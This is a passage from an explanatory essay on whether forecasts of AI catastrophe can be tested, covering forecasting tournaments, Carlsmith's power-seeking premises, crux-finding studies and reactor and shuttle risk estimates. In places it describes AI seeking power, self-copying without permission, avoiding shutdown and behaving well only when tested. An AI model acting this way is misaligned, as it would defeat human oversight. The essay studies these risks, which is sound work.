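The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

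The study could have missed a real relationship, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose better forecasters do give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.3 between true skill and the estimate. If forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true skill, researchers should expect a correlation of only −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 between scores and estimates. Even if all 169 participants answered everything, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 away from zero to be statistically significant, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time.

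If the true correlation were as strong as −0.8, the expected result would be −0.4, which a study of this size would almost always detect. So the result is evidence against the claim that nearly all good forecasters think the risk is tiny, and against the claim that nearly all of them think it is large.

The near-term questions may also have been poorly suited to comparing the accuracy of people with different views of AI risk. According to the tournament's report, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, and questions on which the two groups agree cannot show which is more accurate.

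Even a clear correlation between scores on ordinary questions and catastrophe estimates would be hard to interpret. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The rule gives AI-caused extinction a probability of 0%, and hardly anyone would consider the rule's record good evidence for that figure. A person who tends to expect little change will also tend to score well on such questions and give low estimates for extinction. Her score and her estimate would then have the same cause, so the score would not be evidence for the estimate.

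More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030, when the institute plans to repeat the comparison. That will add evidence about forecasts made eight years ahead, but still only on ordinary questions such as carbon capture and computing budgets.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A much older set of forecasts gives a better idea of how accuracy changes as people forecast further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, as part of his research on expert judgement, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters about events up to 25 years away, and the last of these questions settled in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the scores.

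Forecasters gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those who took part in 1997 also forecast whether various borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly but do change, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success.

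| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored after 25 years | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 | 9 |
| Experts' average Brier score, all time spans | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score, all time spans | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The experts on nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the experts' advantage came from being better at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. Countries that experts put above 50% failed to declare themselves nuclear powers 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. The experts also beat a rule that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else, and accuracy fell with the length of the forecast about two and a half times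 as fast as it did on proliferation.

This is the best evidence that some forecasting skill can persist over 25 years, but there is very little of it. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 counted as proliferation experts, and 11 of the 34 in 1997. The five changes in the table come from just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the researchers asked about the last two in both years. The expert advantage might have looked different if one of the three had held back, or if Iran had tested a bomb. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power, the experts kept their lead. But they accept that a skeptic could attribute the whole result to easy questions in a calm period.

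Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below about 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. This rounding has little effect on Brier scores, but a 3% risk and a 0.38% risk would both have been recorded as zero, so we can't learn from the study whether any forecaster could distinguish them.

Small probabilities are hard to state even without a coarse scale. In a public survey that was part of the institute's 2022 project, estimates of extinction given as odds, such as one in a million, were about a million times lower than those given as percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The employee added that very little research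 has examined how forecasters handle low probabilities. Someone can build an excellent record on questions where the answer is usually between 5% and 95% without ever learning to estimate much smaller probabilities.

Forecasting over long periods also takes some arithmetic. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their figures too little for the longer periods. The proliferation experts, who were also the more accurate group, came closest to the right calculation.

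Only one question in the study, about nuclear war, resembles an AI catastrophe. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an average probability of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and 11% within 25 years. The others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts' average Brier score was much better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If one had occurred before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

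The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 years ahead (29% and 30%) and for 100 years ahead (40% and 42%). Even a reader who fully trusted the experts' record would learn nothing from it about the more distant risk.

### Can AI forecasters supply a longer record?

Human forecasters answer a few dozen or a few hundred questions. AI systems can answer as many as people can write, and they have recently become about as accurate as the best humans. A program that Metaculus ran on one of Google's models came 37th out of 551 in the site's Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2025 (*AI forecasting in 2026*). A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 contest. In late August, while the summer contest was still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

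Forecasting programs also come close to professionals in direct comparisons. In the summer 2026 contest that Wilson describes, a team of the ten best programs nearly tied the team of professional forecasters, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every program. A team of all 274 programs did worse, losing to the professionals by twelve points per question.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses software to generate some questions from economic and other data series and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often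 concern one-off events.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with an old result. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

A more important objection to transfer is that the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price for these questions. *The copier line* (2026) finds that 442 of its 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A program could score well on one-off events by staying close to a price that a crowd had already worked out. AI-caused extinction has no comparable market price because, as with the eclipse bet, nobody could collect the winnings.

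Asking many questions does solve the problem of noise. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 programs answered 297 scored questions in a single season. At that rate, it would not take many years to collect a thousand questions with answers below 1%, which could expose a forecaster who never goes below 1%. But these are ordinary questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Even if we measured a forecaster's skill on them very precisely, we still wouldn't know how well that forecaster estimates the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

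AI forecasters' skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI catastrophes. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says they do well because they can research every part of a question and ground their answers in historical base rates. One read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville used to think that human judgement mattered more, but now believes that people often fall back on it because the full analysis would take too long. For an AI catastrophe there is no good base rate, however much time the forecaster has.

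A long record could still help indirectly. With enough settled questions, researchers could check whether the programs that do best on elections also do best on new technologies, whether those that do best over one month also do best over three years, and whether either pattern holds for rare events. If skill carried over in every case, that would be some reason to expect it to carry over to catastrophe estimates, which differ more from the settled questions. If skill declined with each change, a forecaster's estimate for 2100 would deserve little extra trust, however good its record.

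### Testing models on the past

A more direct test, at least in principle, would be to train a model only on text written before some date, ask it for probabilities of later events that had no precedent at the time, and score the answers. For example, researchers could ask a model trained only on text from before 1914 for the probability that someone would build a single bomb able to destroy a city. The answer would be a long-range forecast of something unfamiliar, and researchers could score thousands of such forecasts without waiting 25 years for the outcomes.

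Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date does not reliably stop it from using that information. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 470 settled questions from Metaculus. The models were still more accurate on questions that had settled before their training data ended than on later ones. Researchers also can't rely on the training cutoff dates that companies publish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that companies publish these dates to warn users about stale answers, and that data collected later, such as users' ratings, can give the model information about events after the cutoff.

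Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after a model's cutoff show that modern text has leaked into its training data. Wrong answers about those events are evidence against leakage only if the model recalls earlier events well, since a model that knew no history would also get them wrong.

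A model's knowledge can thin out before its stated training cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. The researchers gave it year-by-year histories compiled later by scholars and measured how improbable it rated each year's events. The ratings rose gradually, starting well before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up most of the training text for that dynasty end in 1820. The model is about twenty years more out of date than its name suggests, which would matter in a test of how far ahead it can forecast.

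So far, these tests appear to have measured the models' knowledge, not whether they can put sensible probabilities on unprecedented events. Testing that ability would require choosing the events carefully, because the unprecedented events that come to mind, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, mostly happened, and a model that predicted upheaval everywhere would do very well on them. A fair list would need many more events that people in 1913 could have described but that never happened. Human extinction could be included only as one of these.

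## Can an estimate be tested through its parts and early signs?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100, but most such forecasts rest on smaller claims, such as that companies will build AI systems able to outwit us and that these systems will be hard to control. Some of those claims will turn out true or false within a few years, so we may be able to check an estimate in parts. Forecasters could also name warning signs in advance, and we could later see who expected them. Both methods help, but they work worst on the claims that people disagree about most.

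### Six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. To do this, he gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

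| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
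| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about.

Small errors in the premises compound when their probabilities are multiplied. Raising every premise by ten points (stopping at 100% for the last) gives 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or about 13%. Lowering every premise by ten points gives less than 2%, so the high estimate is nearly eight times the low one. Yet hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the probability of premise 5 should be 40% or 50%.

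### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump won. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the forecast had a visible flaw. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

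The same mistake is easy to make with Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage because nobody could control them, then control is difficult, and that should raise the probability of premise 5. Someone who estimates premise 5 without assuming that this damage has happened will give too low a probability, and the error compounds with each extra step.

Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is sound. The probability that six things all happen equals the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones happening, however strongly the steps depend on one another. If a forecaster's product is lower than the estimate she would have given directly, she has learned that her credences are inconsistent and that she needs to revise either the direct estimate or the probabilities she gave the steps.

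Routes that an estimate leaves out are harder to deal with. Carlsmith's figure covers only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also considers people using AI to do harm, careless organizations, competition between developers, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that humans eventually can't reverse. The handover need not involve a trillion-dollar disaster, so humans could be permanently disempowered even if premise 4 were false. If the other routes together carried an independent 5% risk, the total would be about 10%. A low product is therefore a reason to think Carlsmith's route is unlikely, but not that AI is safe.

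### Spreading the uncertainty

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates thinks chains like Carlsmith's give answers that are too high. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six similar steps, assuming that someone has invented artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates presents 1.6% as the best estimate. This is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small products much more weight than a plain average does.

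The simulations produce so many small numbers because they multiply the answers, and a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product unchanged.

This doesn't mean that uncertainty makes the risk smaller. Suppose there are only two steps, and for each of them half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. The simulations will give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% equally often. The median is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 12.5%, but the plain average is 25%, which is also the product of the average answers for the two steps, 50% each. By Lewis's averaging rule, someone who thinks each of these four chances is equally likely to be the true one should report 25%. For the same reason, the plain average of Bates's simulations should be close to 18.7%.

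Random picking also separates answers that came from the same person. Suppose one person gives both steps a 90% probability and another gives both 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Picking each step's answer at random from either person lowers the average to 25%. Bates concedes that the method fails when steps are correlated.

Still, if the respondents' answers are a fair guide to the possible chances, the risk is probably low, but there is a small probability that it is very high. Bates recommends spending more on finding out which is true, and that advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

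Bates's survey also allows a rough test of the worry about long chains, because it asked respondents for the overall probability directly. Their direct answers averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the steps. For the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Going step by step lowered the estimates by about a fifth to a quarter, as the critics predict, but this is small compared with the differences between forecasters.

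### Which steps evidence can reach

We can largely settle Carlsmith's first two premises by watching what companies build and sell. They already sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and they are spending heavily on better ones. Someone redoing his calculation today might reasonably put both premises near 100%, which would raise his estimate from 5% to about 10% without any new evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

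Evidence on the third premise is arriving, but it may never be conclusive. Researchers can test whether their training methods stop today's systems from seeking power. The premise, however, covers more capable systems and every situation they meet in use, including untested ones. A system that can recognize a test might also behave well only during tests.

We could be certain of the fourth premise only after a disaster costing a trillion dollars, though smaller incidents give indirect evidence about it. Only the catastrophe itself could show that the fifth is true. The sixth is mostly a judgement about what would make a future without human control bad, which no observation could settle.

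If Carlsmith's first four premises all came true, his estimates for the remaining two would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. Someone who agreed that the first four had come true but gave premise 5 only a 1% chance would put it at about 1%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 40 even though they agreed about everything observable.

In Bates's survey, the experts and the whole group differed most at this same step. On average, the experts gave a 75.9% probability that AI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity, and the whole group gave 57.0%. The two averages were within seven percentage points of each other on each of the other five steps. Bates concluded that people should study whether we could contain such a system. Researchers can do some of that in advance, but they can't test containment on an AI that could actually disempower humanity.

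### When an early sign tells forecasters apart

Forecasters can also look for an early sign, an event that is more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose Eli still gives an AI catastrophe 0.1% and a new forecaster, Fay, gives it 20%. They agree that a certain sign, perhaps an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission, has an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not.

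The sign is four times as likely to appear before a catastrophe as otherwise, so when it appears, Fay and Eli should both multiply their odds of catastrophe by four. Fay's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and Eli's rise from 1:999 to 4:999.

| | Before | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.025% |
| Fay | 20% | 50% | 5.9% |

Fay and Eli both have good reason to worry more, but they are no closer to agreement. Fay's odds were 250 times Eli's before the sign and still are. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 to 50 percentage points.

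The sign gives a bystander very little evidence about whom to believe. Fay gave it a probability of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%, and Eli gave it 20%. Its appearance favours Fay by 1.6 to 1, and its absence would have favoured Eli by less than 1.2 to 1. The closer two people's probabilities for a sign are, the less it can help a bystander judge which of them is right.

At the other extreme, two people could disagree only about how likely the early sign is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will agree about extinction, whether or not the growth has happened. Forecasters call a question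 like whether this growth will happen a crux, because its answer would change their estimate of the larger question.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether real disputes about AI have cruxes like Alice and Bob's. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their views. It followed up the 2022 tournament, whose participants, some readers had complained, never properly engaged with one another.

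Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The other eleven, whom the researchers called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested many of them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view.

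The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, so this small convergence was partly a response to the news.

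The definition doesn't explain the gap, because the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%, when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it either, since each side could state the other's best arguments well.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. Most were due to be resolved by 2030. For each one, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the two catastrophe probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer was, must average to the participant's overall estimate.

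The crux that most narrowed the disagreement between the two sides concerned METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. A yes would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, and a no would favour the skeptics' by about 1.3 to 1.

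Most of the dispute would remain even if the answer were yes. The median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1%. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean, because some thought it would show that evaluations were catching dangers in time.

Rosenberg and colleagues examine in detail one pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%.

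1. Blake gave the METR question a 15% chance of a yes, and Yael gave it 31.5%.
2. After a yes, Yael would move to 30.5%, and after a no, to 19.4%. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way.
3. A yes would therefore widen the gap to 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2.
4. The researchers combine the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes. Weighted by that figure, the gap is expected to be 21.7 points.

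The best crux in the study would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point. The researchers, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5%, or 1.2 points.

All of that narrowing comes from Blake and Yael's disagreement about how likely the sign is. Yael's 22.9% is the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes. If Blake had also said 31.5%, the expected gap after the answer would be 22.7 points, the same as before. Anyone who expects evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average should already have changed it.

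The crux that mattered most to the skeptics was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median estimate for extinction to at least 5% by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. Both cruxes were about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics wouldn't have changed their own estimates at all in response to the alignment researchers.

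The answer to that question would probably also push the groups' estimates apart. Both groups thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, and in that case the median estimate among concerned participants would rise to 32%.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not have changed their risk estimate on learning whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030, or whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Ten participants thought world economic growth above 15% in a year by 2070 would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of AI that humans could control, and others as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

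### What is left over

Different worldviews don't explain all of the remaining 95% of the gap. The study measured one crux at a time, and several together might explain more. Much also depends on what happens after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so nearly all the skeptics accepted something like Carlsmith's first premise. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

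Part of the remaining disagreement seems to come from how people reason about anything unfamiliar. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large animals after humans arrived, and thought ordinary base rates were a poor guide to something so new.

One concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, noticed that the two sides built their chains in opposite directions. A skeptic lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out. With four such steps, each with a 30% chance of happening, the probability of extinction is 0.8%. Someone on the other side lists what must go right for humanity to survive. With four of those steps, each with a 70% chance, the probability of survival is 24%, so the probability of extinction is 76%. Each step has a 70%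 chance of going well for humanity in both lists, and nearly all of the difference comes from whether we assume that extinction takes one failure or four.

This is a factual disagreement about whether one failure is enough. But it concerns how a future disaster would unfold, so forecasters can't settle it by checking the steps one at a time. Debate may not settle it either. Scholars with rival theories have run adversarial collaborations, usually with experiments they could perform. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted as a result, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

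### Question trees and the first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find better cruxes by arranging them in a tree, where the answer to one question determines the next. Suppose a forecaster gives METR's finding a 30% chance by 2030. If it happens, the next question is whether governments will enforce a pause in AI development by 2035, which she thinks is 40% likely. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with the pause and 40% without it. If METR doesn't report the finding by then, she puts the risk at 10%.

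Her estimate after a yes is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40%, or 28%, and her estimate today is 0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 10%, or 15.4%. Others can now check whether she updates as her reasoning implies. If METR reports the finding and she still says 15%, she either has new evidence or has abandoned that reasoning. The 10% and 40% at the ends of the branches are still opinions.

For its 2024 report on the method, the institute interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction. On average, the questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is good evidence that careful interviews produce better questions, but weaker evidence that those questions are good enough, because the popular ones may have been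 almost uninformative.

Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study are due to be settled in 2030, but one appears to have been settled already. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The median skeptic of AI risk had given such a result a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the outcome favours the skeptics by 2 to 1.

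The proof should hardly change either group's estimate of catastrophe. The skeptics had said their estimate would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The concerned group had said 20% after a yes and 24% after a no, so the proof should leave them slightly less worried. These were ten-minute forecasts by small groups, and one result at 2 to 1 is weak evidence about their other beliefs.

It is also unclear whether people update their estimates as they say they will. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two deadly or very costly AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17%, lower than the estimate if the disasters never happened. The concerned group had also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet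 three of them lowered theirs during the study because governments were paying attention. The institute could now ask all 22 participants whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed their estimates as they predicted.

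## How have probabilities for other disasters held up?

Engineers and scientists have published probabilities for other disasters before any had happened. Some of those disasters have happened since, and for others, people have found ways to check the figures without waiting for the disaster to happen.

### Reactor meltdowns

In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely the worst nuclear power plant accident it could imagine was, one in which a reactor lost its cooling water and every safeguard failed. The experts put the probability at about one in a million for each year a reactor runs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted in 1957 that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

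Eighteen years later its successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published a calculation in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. The study took 60 people three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. American reactors of the kinds it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, but that record was too short to support a very low estimate of the meltdown rate. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 67 per reactor-year, there would have been a 5% chance of no meltdown in 200 reactor-years.

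Rasmussen's team therefore worked from parts that fail often enough to have a record, such as pumps, pipes and valves. They combined these failure rates using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Engineers estimate the probability of each path that ends in a meltdown and add these probabilities together. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

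As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reactor's emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both pumps need. When called on, each pump fails 10% of the time and the valve fails 1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. In the fault tree, adding the valve's 1% gives the whole system a failure rate of about 2%, which goes into the first row of the event tree.

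| What goes wrong first | How often, per reactor-year | Chance that cooling then fails | Meltdowns per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooling pipe bursts | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2 in 100,000 |
| The plant loses outside power | 1 in 10 | 0.03% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Either | | | 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000 |

The real study covered thousands of paths and also found a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. Analysts still present results this way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* converts an example probability of 3.8 in 100,000 to one accident every 26,316 years.

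The calculation is only as reliable as its list of things that can go wrong. If a single flood or maintenance mistake disables both pumps 4% of the time, emergency cooling fails about 6% of the time, and the total rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 11,000. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that nobody could prove they had found every path to an accident, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises about AI, just as Rasmussen's team multiplied the probabilities of the steps on each path, but nobody has failure records for any of the premises.

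Critics attacked the study at once. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, tells the story in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" hid how uncertain they were. The NRC disavowed the summary, which had stated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteor was. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident involved a small leak of cooling water and operator error, which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk, and regulators gradually returned to its methods.

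The meltdown seemed to count against the study's main estimate, however. American reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years since the study came out, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about a 1% chance of a meltdown in that time. Exactly one meltdown would have been about 17 times more probable at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The longer record, however, favours the study. American power reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975 with only one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. The chance of exactly one in that time is about 19% at the study's estimated rate, compared with about 4% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, which would lead us to expect about five. The record is therefore nearly five times as likely under the study's estimate. Some of that good record is due to reforms after Three Mile Island, which made reactors safer than the ones Rasmussen's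 team examined.

Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Leaving out some partial melts at small or early plants, five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's figure and at the edge of its stated margin of error. But the study did not cover Chernobyl's reactor design, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives a rate of about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

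So the meltdown estimate was roughly right, as far as anyone can tell from so few accidents. The study's estimates of deaths have barely been tested. The study put the probability of an accident killing at least a thousand people at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, 20,000 reactor-years without such an accident would not be surprising.

### The Space Shuttle

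NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost it twice, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

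The higher estimates drew on past rocket flights. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable after excluding the early flights of new designs, and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count had carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

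Feynman estimated the reliability of the space shuttle's main engines from their test record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied at least one failure in every 500 engine-flights.

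The flight record can now settle the argument between managers and engineers.

| Record | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 | Ratio in favour of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss in the first 25 flights | 20% | 0.025% | about 790 |
| One loss in the next 110 flights | 37% | 0.11% | about 330 |
| Two losses in all 135 flights | 24% | 0.00009% | about 260,000 |

Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger, and the accident may have influenced some of the engineers, so the fairest test leaves out the first 25 flights. The remaining 110 flights still favour the engineers' estimates by 330 to 1, even though NASA had redesigned the rocket joints that failed on Challenger.

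The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. In 2011, as the program was ending, NASA analysts reassessed its history using the same kind of event and fault trees that the NRC uses. They put the risk at around 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. The first 25 flights were enough to discredit 1 in 100,000 but not to distinguish 1 in 10 from 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is 0.99²⁴ × 0.01, or 0.79%, if the risk is 1 in 100, and 0.9²⁴ × 0.1, or 0.80%, if it is 1 in 10.

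*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses Challenger to defend rough probabilities for AI. It argues that the engineers who worried about the shuttle also lacked large statistical trials, so the difference between their case and AI is one of degree. Decision-makers must work with whatever estimates they have, which is a good reason not to ignore a warning just because it lacks a precise number. But the difference in degree is large. The shuttle engineers knew the history of thousands of rockets, had hours of engine tests to study, and could inspect damaged seals after each flight. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligent AI.

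### Asteroids

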